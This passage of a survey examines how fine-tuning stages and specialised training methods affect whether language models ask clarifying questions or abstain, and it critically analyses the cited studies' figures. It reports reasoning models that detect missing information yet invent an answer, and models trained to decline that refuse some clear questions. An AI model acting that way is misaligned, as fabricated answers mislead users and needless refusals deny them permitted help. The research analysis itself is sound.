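Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm developers use for this kind of training, shows the effect on the model. It collects several attempts at the same problem and gives each one an advantage,

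A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose that a model tries "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" eight times and the answer key says 9.9:

| Reply | Number of attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
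| 9.9 | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 9.11 | 3 | 0 | −0.77 |
| A clarifying question | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |

Training discourages the clarifying question exactly as much as the wrong answer.

Most RLVR problems are clear and should be answered, so training on them alone gives a model no signal about when not to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with maths problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement training could cut how often models declined to answer by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, the models regained much of their ability to decline. This suggests that the problem lies in what developers reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. Developers can also overcorrect. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that faced no penalty for declining answerable questions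 declined far too many of them.

SFT does not inherently bias models toward answering instead of asking. According to *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), SFT on suitable conversations quickly taught models when to ask for clarification, but using the user's reply was harder for them. Even when a Llama model had correctly asked, its final answer was right only 28% of the time.

### An early test of the training stages

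Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning reduces clarifying questions in conversation. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade people to donate to charity. Before each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model read the conversation so far and wrote its own version of that message. GPT-4 then labelled the messages by type. In the English lessons, 3.77% of the teachers' messages were clarifying questions, compared with 0.57% of GPT-3.5's. In the other two collections, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification.

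To find out which stage was responsible, the researchers fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B themselves, first with SFT and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They saved ten versions during each stage and compared them with the human supporters on the emotional-support conversations. Their main measure was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often the model and the person agree on whether to ask for clarification, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa showed no trend during SFT, but it fell during DPO, with a correlation of −0.78 between the amount of training and agreement.

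A strong correlation shows that the decline was fairly steady but doesn't measure its size. In the published comparison, clarifying questions rose from 0.47% of messages after SFT to 0.93% after DPO, but each model wrote at most about 1,100 messages, so these are no more than about five and ten questions. Kappa was 0.12 after SFT and 0.10 after DPO, and both margins of error were larger than the values. The Mistral experiment is therefore weak evidence that DPO made the model worse at choosing when to ask, and no evidence that it made the model ask less.

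The Mistral comparison also left out the untuned model. However, Shaikh and colleagues did include an untuned model in a second comparison, which used versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human feedback:

| Source of the messages | Clarifying questions | Agreement with a person on when to ask (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, untuned | 3.01% | 0.14 |
| After SFT | 2.24% | 0.14 |
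| After SFT and DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| After SFT and RLHF | 2.58% | 0.07 |
| People | 3.05% | 0.48 (between two new recruits) |

The untuned model asked for clarification almost as often as people did, which makes sense for a base model because the prompt was a conversation between people. But it usually asked at different points from the original supporter.

SFT made clarifying questions rarer, and preference optimisation reduced agreement about when to ask them. But the largest difference in frequency between the Llama versions is only about ten messages. The human kappa is also uncertain, because it comes from an exercise that included only four clarifying questions. In that exercise, two newly recruited people each wrote the next message, whereas the models' kappas measure agreement with the original supporter. The results are consistent with fine-tuning discouraging clarifying questions,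 but they are too small to establish it.

### What counts as abstention

A much larger comparison suggests the opposite about preference optimisation. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. It measures *abstention*, which covers any reply that declines to give one definite answer. Such replies include asking for clarification, saying "I don't know", pointing out a false assumption and, for ambiguous questions, answering by cases. "9.9 is the bigger decimal, but 9.11 is the later version" would therefore count as an abstention, even though it answers the question under both readings. A rise in abstention may not mean that a model asks more questions.

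A small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, about as often as the larger judges Meta tried. The judge's instructions included a label showing whether the tested model was supposed to abstain, with a warning that the label might be wrong. This could have made the judge more likely to classify a reply as an abstention when one was expected.

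The main score is recall, which measures how often a model abstained when it should have. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, but most models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered.

### Abstention after each training stage

To separate the effects of the stages, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama 3.1. Its developers published a version after each stage of fine-tuning. The table gives average recall, along with accuracy on questions that do have an answer:

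| Stage | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
| SFT | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DPO | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

DPO raised recall by ten percentage points at both sizes, so preference optimisation doesn't have to make models worse at abstaining. RLVR lowered recall by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clear-cut answers harmed how the models handled uncertain questions. The drop fits the incentive described above, but it was small in Tülu.

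The base models' scores are harder to interpret. Only the fine-tuned models received their questions in a chat template, so the base and SFT models differ in both training and prompt format. A base model may also fail to give a definite answer because its output went off topic, and a judge could mistake that for an abstention. The comparisons between SFT, DPO and RLVR are easier to interpret because all three use a chat template.

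Recall rose during SFT and DPO for most kinds of question, but fell for *underspecified context*, where a passage or problem leaves out a necessary fact. For example, a question might ask how fast a ladder is sliding without giving its length. Most of the drop came at SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues think Tülu's training data may have contained too few examples of this kind. Of the 30 datasets and subsets in the test, 12 are about underspecified context, which helps explain why the smaller model's average hardly changed at SFT.

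*Stick to What You Know* (2026), another study of open models, also finds that later training stages can help. DPO made the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 decline more questions and make more claims that the evidence supported. RLVR then raised the share of its claims that were supported.

A model can abstain more often and still become more confident in its mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) put 22,267 questions to each stage of Tülu 3 and found that confident wrong answers rose from 63 (0.28% of questions) in the base model to 258 (1.16%) after SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models are often overconfident, but neither result concerns ambiguous questions.

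### Questions like 9.11 and 9.9

"Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" fits AbstentionBench's category of *underspecified intent*, which covers questions that leave open what the user wants. A typical example is "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", which doesn't identify the team.

Models seem to handle underspecified intent better than underspecified context, where facts are missing. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the model, abstained on 82% of questions with underspecified intent and 69% of those with underspecified context. Across all categories, it abstained 66% of the time, compared with 44% for its base model. Kirichenko and colleagues also report that Tülu improved during SFT and DPO, with underspecified context as the notable exception.

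However, the category is not a close match for the question about 9.11 and 9.9. One of its three sets of questions consists of nonsense such as "doable computer circle forest". Unlike such nonsense, the bare question has a very likely reading. The researchers also excluded a set of questions with missing dates because those questions usually have several valid answers, rather than none. They might have excluded 9.11 and 9.9 for the same reason.

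Tülu had an advantage in this category as well. The nonsense questions come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models shouldn't simply comply with, and Tülu's fine-tuning data included other examples from CoCoNot. Some of Tülu's improvement may therefore come from practice on very similar questions, a problem Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge. Such improvement would still show that fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, but not that the model will also abstain when it meets unfamiliar kinds of ambiguity.

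### The drop in reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger loss in models that developers had fine-tuned to write out long reasoning. They compared two such models with the ordinary fine-tuned models from which developers had made them:

| Original model | Recall before reasoning training | Reasoning model | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% |
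| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | s1.1 32B | 43% |

The paper reports this as a 24% average drop, but the figures show a drop of 24 percentage points. The models lost 30% and 39% of their original recall.

These models don't show that RLVR directly caused the loss. DeepSeek made its model by training Llama on the output of the larger R1 model, which is a form of SFT. If R1 nearly always gives a definite answer, the Llama model could have learned that habit from R1's output without going through RLVR itself. The loss is also not inevitable. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, although undisclosed differences in their training make the comparison rough.

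The written reasoning suggests that some of these models detect the problem and answer anyway. On the ladder question, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing. It then tried different lengths to find one that fit the multiple-choice options, and chose 6√2 metres per second. Across the test, reasoning texts expressed uncertainty more often than final answers did. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

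More recent models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The test used questions from AbstentionBench and school maths problems with one necessary number removed. The prompt warned the reasoning models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was, but they still did worse on questions that called for abstention than on answerable ones. The ordinary versions did better on the questions that called for abstention, a result that came from four of the six pairs.

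Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused this gap between answering and abstaining. However, the gap would also widen if the training only improved the models' answers, so its size doesn't measure how much worse they became at abstaining. It is more telling that the models needed no more than about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. Much of the rest may have been redundant. In the same paper, a reward that penalised this extra reasoning improved abstention, so reasoning at length doesn't have to weaken it.

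Nearly all the maths problems in these comparisons can't be solved without the missing number, so answering them directly is a failure, but a direct answer is often the best reply to the question about 9.11 and 9.9 when it is asked without context.

### Do models know when a question is ambiguous?

Models may recognise ambiguity without acting on it. Su and Cardie (2026) tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing*, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. They had ten models answer the questions, then separately judge whether each was ambiguous.

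The models usually answered directly more than 95% of the time, and they never asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The model that asked most often, which the paper calls Claude 3.5 Haiku, did so on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the unambiguous ones, so ambiguity doesn't seem to have prompted its questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages generally made clarifying questions even rarer.

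The judgments are the evidence that the models "know". GPT-4o correctly called 80.3% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, which sounds impressive until one looks at the other questions:

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Unambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clarified questions called ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
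| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

The last column covers versions of the ambiguous questions that state a single reading. GPT-4o still labeled about two thirds of them ambiguous. A model that labels almost everything ambiguous will be right about most of the ambiguous questions even if it can't distinguish them from clear ones.

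A fairer score averages a model's accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous questions. By that measure, the ten models scored between 51% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable, since the people who labelled AmbigQA could have missed a second reading. Even so, most of these results are too weak to show that a model knows when a question is ambiguous. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4.1 than for most of the others, because it called ambiguous questions ambiguous noticeably more often than their clarified versions. Yet it asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions.

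Su and Cardie asked the models to answer the questions directly, so that instruction may be why some of them didn't mention ambiguity. The researchers blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. That is plausible, but they didn't compare base models or training stages, so their results can't show when the behavior arose.

The models are also fairly old, mostly from 2025 or earlier. The versions of Claude are unclear because one table in the paper lists Claude 4.5 models instead of Claude 3.5.

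### Newer models

Two tests with models from 2026 give very different impressions of how often models ask clarifying questions. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave models ambiguous questions without hinting that they were ambiguous. A simulated user had one reading in mind, answered relevant questions and corrected wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually tried to answer in their first reply. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation.

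Dutta and colleagues call a conversation clean if it contains no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions. GPT-5.4 had a clean conversation 31.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 30.5%. The test turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading. A model that always assumed one valid reading and never asked would therefore have 1,142 clean conversations out of 3,649, or 31.3%. The two models did about as well as this strategy.

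The test makes guessing look worse than it would be in practice, because it gives every reading equal weight. If 95% of real users meant decimals, a model that always assumed decimals would be right 95% of the time, but it would be right only half the time in a test that counted the decimal and component readings equally.

GPT-5.4 also had trouble when Dutta and colleagues told it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity:

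| AmbigQA, averages per conversation | No instruction | Told to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted score) | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Length of conversation in turns | 1.90 | 4.20 |

It made fewer wrong assumptions but asked many repeated or unhelpful questions, and the share of clean conversations fell to 24.6%. A model that rarely asks questions may therefore also be bad at asking them, and telling it to ask more doesn't fix that. Shaikh and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-3.5, which asked for clarification more often when told to, but not at the points where people did.

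By contrast, most models tested in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) averaged about one clarifying question or more per conversation. GPT-4.1, which almost never asked in Su and Cardie's test, averaged 1.2 and worked out what the user wanted 79% of the time. Ta and colleagues had kept only questions that were visibly ambiguous and had no dominant reading, and they allowed up to five rounds of clarification. The contrast suggests that how often a model asks depends heavily on the questions and the setting, so a low rate in one test doesn't show that fine-tuning has removed the ability to ask.

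Their results also complicate the picture of reasoning models. Ta and colleagues tested three models with reasoning switched on and off:

| Model | Questions per conversation, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 1.07 | 0.96 |

With reasoning switched on, two of the models asked for clarification slightly less often and the third slightly more often. Switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training behind it, so we can't use this comparison to measure how that training changed the models. But it suggests that writing out their reasoning doesn't by itself stop them from asking when a question clearly needs clarification.

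## Training methods that make models ask

When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguous questions, many of its clarifying questions were repeated or irrelevant. To ask well, a model has to notice that a question has several readings, decide whether to ask about them, and word a clarifying question that will reveal which one the user means.

A model can have one of these skills without the others. It might detect both readings of "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" and still ask "Could you give me more context?", which leaves the user to work out what was unclear. Or it might word the question well but ask it when a pupil has just mentioned decimals. Most training methods improve only one or two of the skills.

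### Learning from example questions

The simplest method is SFT on conversations in which the assistant asks good questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, had GPT-4 write the examples. They gave it a factual question and a set of possible answers, and it wrote a clarifying question and, for each answer, the reply of a user who wanted that answer. They collected 8,800 clarifying questions this way. The possible answers came from people who had labelled AmbigQA for half of the questions and from guesses by Llama 2 7B for the rest.

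These examples teach a model how to word a question but teach it little about when to ask. A model trained only on clarifying questions will ask every time. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in examples of direct answers, Llama 2 asked on 12% of the test questions, Llama 3 on 40% and Google's Gemma on 43%. All three had trained on the same examples, so whether a model asked seems to have depended heavily on the starting model.

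Imitation also can't tell a model whether a question was useful. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had a model discover useful questions by trial and error:

1. GPT-4 reads a request, such as which wine goes best with steak, and a description of a fictional person. It writes an ideal reply for that person.
2. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small fine-tuned model, reads only the request. It questions the person, played by another model, for up to three rounds. It does this ten times.
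3. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the ideal reply most probable, according to the original Mistral model.
4. They fine-tune the original model on its own questions from the kept conversations, then repeat the process with the improved model.

The data covered 550 requests and 110 fictional people. After two rounds of training, the model's replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

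Training on the questions alone caused the model to start losing its ability to answer. Andukuri and colleagues fixed this by adding a final reply, written by the model itself, to each training conversation. Using GPT-4's ideal replies instead led the model to make things up.

STaR-GATE trains a model to word questions but not to decide whether to ask them, because every training conversation contains questions and the researchers' software controlled when the questioning stopped. The method also suits matters of taste better than the 9.11 question, where the model only has to find out whether the user means decimals.

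### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

A judge who sees only the next reply has little reason to prefer a question to an answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the conversation continue before judging. Their model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. For each valid answer to the original question, there is a simulated user who wants that answer. Each simulated user replies to the clarifying question, the model gives its final answer, and a program checks whether it matches what the user wanted. The score of a reply r is

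S(r) = (1/k) × (number of simulated users who get the answer they want),

where k is the number of simulated users. A direct answer gets its score in the same way, except that every user receives the same answer. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins. The rankings then become preference pairs for DPO.

For "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?", one simulated user means decimals and wants 9.9, while the other means versions and wants 9.11. The last column below subtracts 0.2 for the extra turn, the same penalty for asking as in the earlier examples:

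| Reply | Decimal user | Version user | Score | Score with a turn cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9. | Right | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do you mean decimals or version numbers? | Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Do you want a short answer or an explanation? | Right | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The question about decimals and versions scores higher than the direct answer in both columns, and would at any turn penalty below 0.5. The question about length doesn't separate the readings, because both users might reply "short" and the model would still have to guess. In this example, it answers 9.9 both times. Without a turn penalty, that question ties with the direct answer and loses under the tie rule. The method therefore discourages useless questions as well as rewarding useful ones.

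It also discourages questions whose answers the model can't use. If the model compares decimals wrongly and answers 9.11 whatever the user says, asking scores 0.5, the same as answering 9.11 without asking.

The label can change if the simulated users reflect how often people mean each reading. If 95 out of 100 mean decimals, the direct answer scores 0.95, while the good question scores 1.0 without a penalty for the extra turn and 0.8 with one. Zhang and colleagues' rule penalizes the extra turn only in ties, and it gives each valid answer one simulated user no matter how few people want it. If their training data had included the 9.11 question, the method would have taught the model to ask too often.

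DPO also discards the size of the difference. If q is the clarifying question and a the direct answer, the loss for this pair is

−log σ(β[log(p(q)/p₀(q)) − log(p(a)/p₀(a))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), p is the model's current probability for a reply, p₀ is its probability before DPO, and β sets how strongly the model's changes count. Before any training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the answer, the loss falls to 0.223 with β = 1. The formula contains no scores, so a question that wins by 1.0 to 0.5 has the same effect as one that wins by 1.0 to 0.99.

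An answer by cases, such as "9.9 as a decimal, 9.11 as a version", would score 0 under this scoring because it doesn't exactly match the answer either user wants, even though it serves both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their systems can't give several answers at once and suggest adding this ability in future work. This gap is serious for the 9.11 question, because an answer by cases was the best reply in the earlier example with evenly split readings.

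### Did the models learn when to ask?

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training | How often it asked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on direct answers | 0% | 24.8 |
| SFT on clarifying questions | 100% | 31.5 |
| The same, then DPO with an ordinary reward model | 100% | 30.9 |
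| The same, then DPO with simulated conversations | 100% | 36.5 |
| SFT on both kinds of reply | 40% | 28.2 |
| The same, then DPO with simulated conversations | 57% | 29.1 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on 3.8 million judgments of single replies, but it didn't help Llama 3 choose better questions. Scoring questions by the resulting answers raised Llama 3's F1 by five points over SFT, with similar or larger gains for Llama 2 and Gemma. This is good evidence that the method improves the wording of questions.

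The evidence that the method improves the decision whether to ask is weaker. The Llama 2 version that could either ask or answer agreed with people's ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time. Asking at random, as often as the model did, would have given 52.1%. A separate model trained only to make the decision reached 59.0%. Zhang and colleagues' model was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random choice.

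The simulated users may also have made asking look more useful than it is. Always asking raised Llama 3's F1 on *unambiguous* questions from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when there is only one reading. But the simulated users already knew the answers they wanted, so their replies could contain hints. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer itself, but not those with vaguer clues. For example, a simulated user asking who wrote a novel could reply that the author is Russian, which a real user usually wouldn't know. This is less of a problem for the 9.11 question, because a real user knows whether the numbers are decimals.

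### Teaching the decision with few conversations

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the decision to ask and uses as few as 50 training conversations. Its method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), needs conversations with each assistant message labeled "clarify" or "answer".

For each message, the researchers first build a preference pair. The preferred reply is the real one from the conversation, and Google's Gemini Ultra writes the rejected reply to do the opposite. For example, if the real assistant asked which year the user meant, Gemini answers without asking.

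During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it answers when it should have asked, or asks when it should have answered, its reply becomes the new rejected example. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange then becomes the preferred example if the final answer is good, or the rejected example if it is bad. DPO then updates the model.

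Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr 7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and compared ACT with SFT and with ordinary DPO, which used a stronger model's replies as the preferred examples and a weaker model's as the rejected ones. The table shows results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about company finances. The decision score is the average of the F1 scores for asking and answering, so a model can't do well by always answering.

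| Method | Decision, 50 conversations | Decision, 250 conversations | Answers after asking, 50 | Answers after asking, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 86.9 | 43.5 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.4 | 87.7 | 35.6 | 57.4 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 89.6 | 57.2 | 62.0 |

ACT had a large advantage when trained on 50 conversations, but with 250, most of its lead in deciding whether to ask or answer disappeared. In one example, a user asked for a company's total liabilities from a table covering 2018 and 2019. The SFT model gave the 2019 figure, while the ACT model asked which year the user meant and then correctly gave the 2018 figure.

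The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Removing the model's own replies lowered the decision score at 50 conversations from 82.2 to 74.8. Removing the simulated continuation lowered that score only to 81.4, but it lowered the score for answers after asking from 57.2 to 50.1. So the model mainly learned when to ask from practising on its own replies, and how to use what the user said from the simulated continuation.

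ACT improved the decision about whether to ask much less on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Its decision score was between 51 and 53 for every amount of training data. A model that never asked would score about 47 if roughly 88% of the questions were clear, as the accuracy figures suggest. On a third task, writing database queries, SFT with 250 conversations already made the right choice 99.8% of the time. The researchers had created that task's ambiguous requests by systematically altering clear ones, which may have made them easy to spot.

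Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so these results don't show whether the training transfers to new kinds of ambiguity. They also warn that the method treats the labels as objective. If the people in the training conversations asked unnecessary questions, the model will learn to ask them too.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

ACT judges a conversation mainly by its final answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also took into account how much the user had to read and write. They scored a conversation by

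R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity,

where λ controls the penalty for length and a language model judges interactivity, meaning how engaging the assistant is. To reward a single reply, they simulated several ways in which the conversation could continue and averaged R over them. A clarifying question earns a high reward if it leads to a better result later and a low one if it only makes the conversation longer. The length penalty does the same job as the turn cost in the 9.11 example.

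Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They also tested the starting model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions:

| Model | Document editing | Code that passes tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Starting model, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| After online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The document score measures overlap with a target article. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% over the best baseline, but that percentage is relative to low starting scores. Training improved on prompting by about two to four points on each task. The prompted model sometimes interrupted the conversation with unnecessary questions.

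Interactivity scores in document editing rose from 62 for the prompted model to 92 after training. This gain is less meaningful than it seems because the training directly rewarded high interactivity ratings from a language model.

Better evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote documents with the help of an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time. Testing with real people matters because the training had relied on a simulated user who was given the target problem in advance, whereas real people may still be working out what they want. But the study covered only writing, and people who welcome a question about the tone of an article may find any question annoying when they just want to know which of two numbers is bigger.

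### Rewards for identifying missing information

The standard RLVR reward treats a clarifying question as a wrong answer, but developers can change it. *Abstain-R1* rewards a model for saying that it can't answer and correctly explaining what is missing:

| Type of question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
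| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

A second language model checks the explanation against a reference. There is also a reward of 1 for using the required format.

The penalty of −1 for declining an answerable question strongly affects when a model should decline. Suppose a model answers 70% of answerable questions correctly and gives correct explanations for 80% of unanswerable ones. If u is the probability that a question is unanswerable, declining earns 0.86u − (1 − u) on average and answering earns 0.7(1 − u), so declining is better only when u is above about 66%. Without the penalty, the threshold drops to about 45%.

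The experiments show the same effect. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained first with SFT on 4,600 examples and then with GRPO, using about 30% unanswerable questions. The model wrongly declined 20.4% of answerable questions with the penalty and 36.2% without it.

Before training, the model declined 9.4% of unanswerable questions and correctly explained the problem in 0.6%. Training with SFT and reinforcement learning raised these figures to 68.1% and 55.1%. With reinforcement learning alone, the model still declined 65.1% but correctly explained the problem in only 8.5%. So reinforcement learning alone could teach the model to decline, but the model needed the SFT examples to learn how to explain why.

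Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, which the paper describes as preserved performance. But the same training without unanswerable questions raised it to 67.5%, so learning to decline seems to have substantially reduced the gain, at least for a model this small.

A model may also detect that information is missing and answer anyway, as the s1.1 model did when it made up a length for the ladder. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) targets this failure with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model must begin its reasoning by checking whether it has enough information and writing either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop and decline to answer.

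Training starts with SFT on 1,091 examples in this format and continues with GRPO. The reward depends on whether the reply is right and whether it agrees with the initial judgment. A small extra term favours shorter reasoning when the model has wrongly tried to answer an unanswerable question.

| Model | Noticed missing information | Declined to answer | Correct on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
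| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| After Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| After Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After training, both models nearly always declined once they had noticed a problem. They also became too cautious, and DeepSeek's model declined 7.6% of clear questions and Qwen's 5.3%, when neither had declined any before. Gu and colleagues argue that the extra caution is worthwhile in fields such as medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal.

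Neither method would work unchanged on the 9.11 question. Abstain-R1 leaves out questions whose meaning is unclear, and Judge-Then-Solve trains a model to decline rather than ask the user a question. If developers labelled the 9.11 question "unanswerable", these rewards would train a model to refuse a question that has a good answer under each reading.

### Returning several readings and answers

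Another option is to train a model to list the readings and answer each one. Tang and colleagues mention work by Irina Saparina and Mirella Lapata that represents ambiguity as pairs of an interpretation and an answer. For the 9.11 question, the pairs would be "as decimals, 9.9" and "as versions, 9.11". This trains the model to notice the readings, and it doesn't require a simulated user because the model gives every reading and answer in one reply.

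Developers could reward such a reply by comparing its answers with the full set of valid ones. A reply with both answers would have an F1 of 1. A reply with only 9.9 would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. Adding an invented third answer to the two correct ones would reduce the F1 to 0.8.

This reward avoids the mistake of scoring an answer by cases as 0, but it would favour listing both readings even if 99% of users meant decimals, a problem similar to over-asking. It also works less well as the number of readings grows, since most people would rather answer one question than read ten answers.

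### Using disagreement to trigger a question

Some methods, such as ACT, need labels that show when to ask. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, get such labels from disagreement between models. Five different models answer a question, and software groups the answers by meaning. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the disagreement is the entropy

E = −Σ p_i log p_i.

The entropy E is 0 if all five models give the same answer and rises as their answers spread out. CLAIM marks a question as needing clarification if E is at least 0.45. One different answer is enough to reach that threshold, since four answers of 9.9 and one of 9.11 give an entropy of 0.50 with natural logarithms.

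Models can also disagree because some make mistakes. Suppose two models correctly answer 9.9 and three answer 9.11 because they compare the decimals wrongly. The entropy is 0.67, so the question looks ambiguous even though all five models read it the same way. CLAIM partly guards against this by having another model separately judge whether the question is missing information, and a further model settle any conflict between that judgment and the entropy.

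CLAIM chooses what to ask by generating three clarifying questions and simulating a user's reply to each. The five models then answer again, and the question that reduces entropy the most becomes the training example. If the user replies "decimals" and all five models now answer 9.9, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0. If three of them still answer 9.11, the entropy stays at 0.67, which suggests that the original disagreement came from errors.

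Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 examples built this way to train one eight-billion-parameter model with SFT and then GRPO. The trained model decides by itself, so users don't have to wait for five other models. Choosing questions by how much they reduced entropy improved their content. On one test, SFT models asked about the right missing detail 55.2% of the time with this step and 43.1% without it.

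Deciding whether to ask remained difficult. On CLAMBER, a test that covers several kinds of ambiguity, CLAIM was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for ClariLM, an earlier model trained on about 120,000 examples, and 62.3% for Qwen3-14B with no special training. On IN3, a test of vague task requests, ClariLM did slightly better than CLAIM.

The comparison also shows that this skill can transfer poorly. Yang and colleagues trained a model on IN3's examples, and it made the right choice 89.8% of the time on IN3 but only 56.0% on CLAMBER. A model trained on vague requests to plan a trip or build a website might therefore learn little about when to ask whether 9.11 is a decimal.

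Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, involves no training. It asks a model several times to list every plausible answer, then has the model write a clarified question for each one. The model answers each clarified question several times, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. For the 9.11 question, a model might list both numerals. If it reliably answers 9.11 to "Which is the later Debian release, 9.11 or 9.9?", CircleClar keeps 9.11. The number of answers kept determines whether the model asks, answers or declines.

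The check removes many false alternatives, but it can't catch a consistent mistake. If a model always ranks 9.11 above 9.9 as a decimal, it will answer 9.11 again when asked "Which is bigger as a decimal?", and the wrong answer will pass the check.

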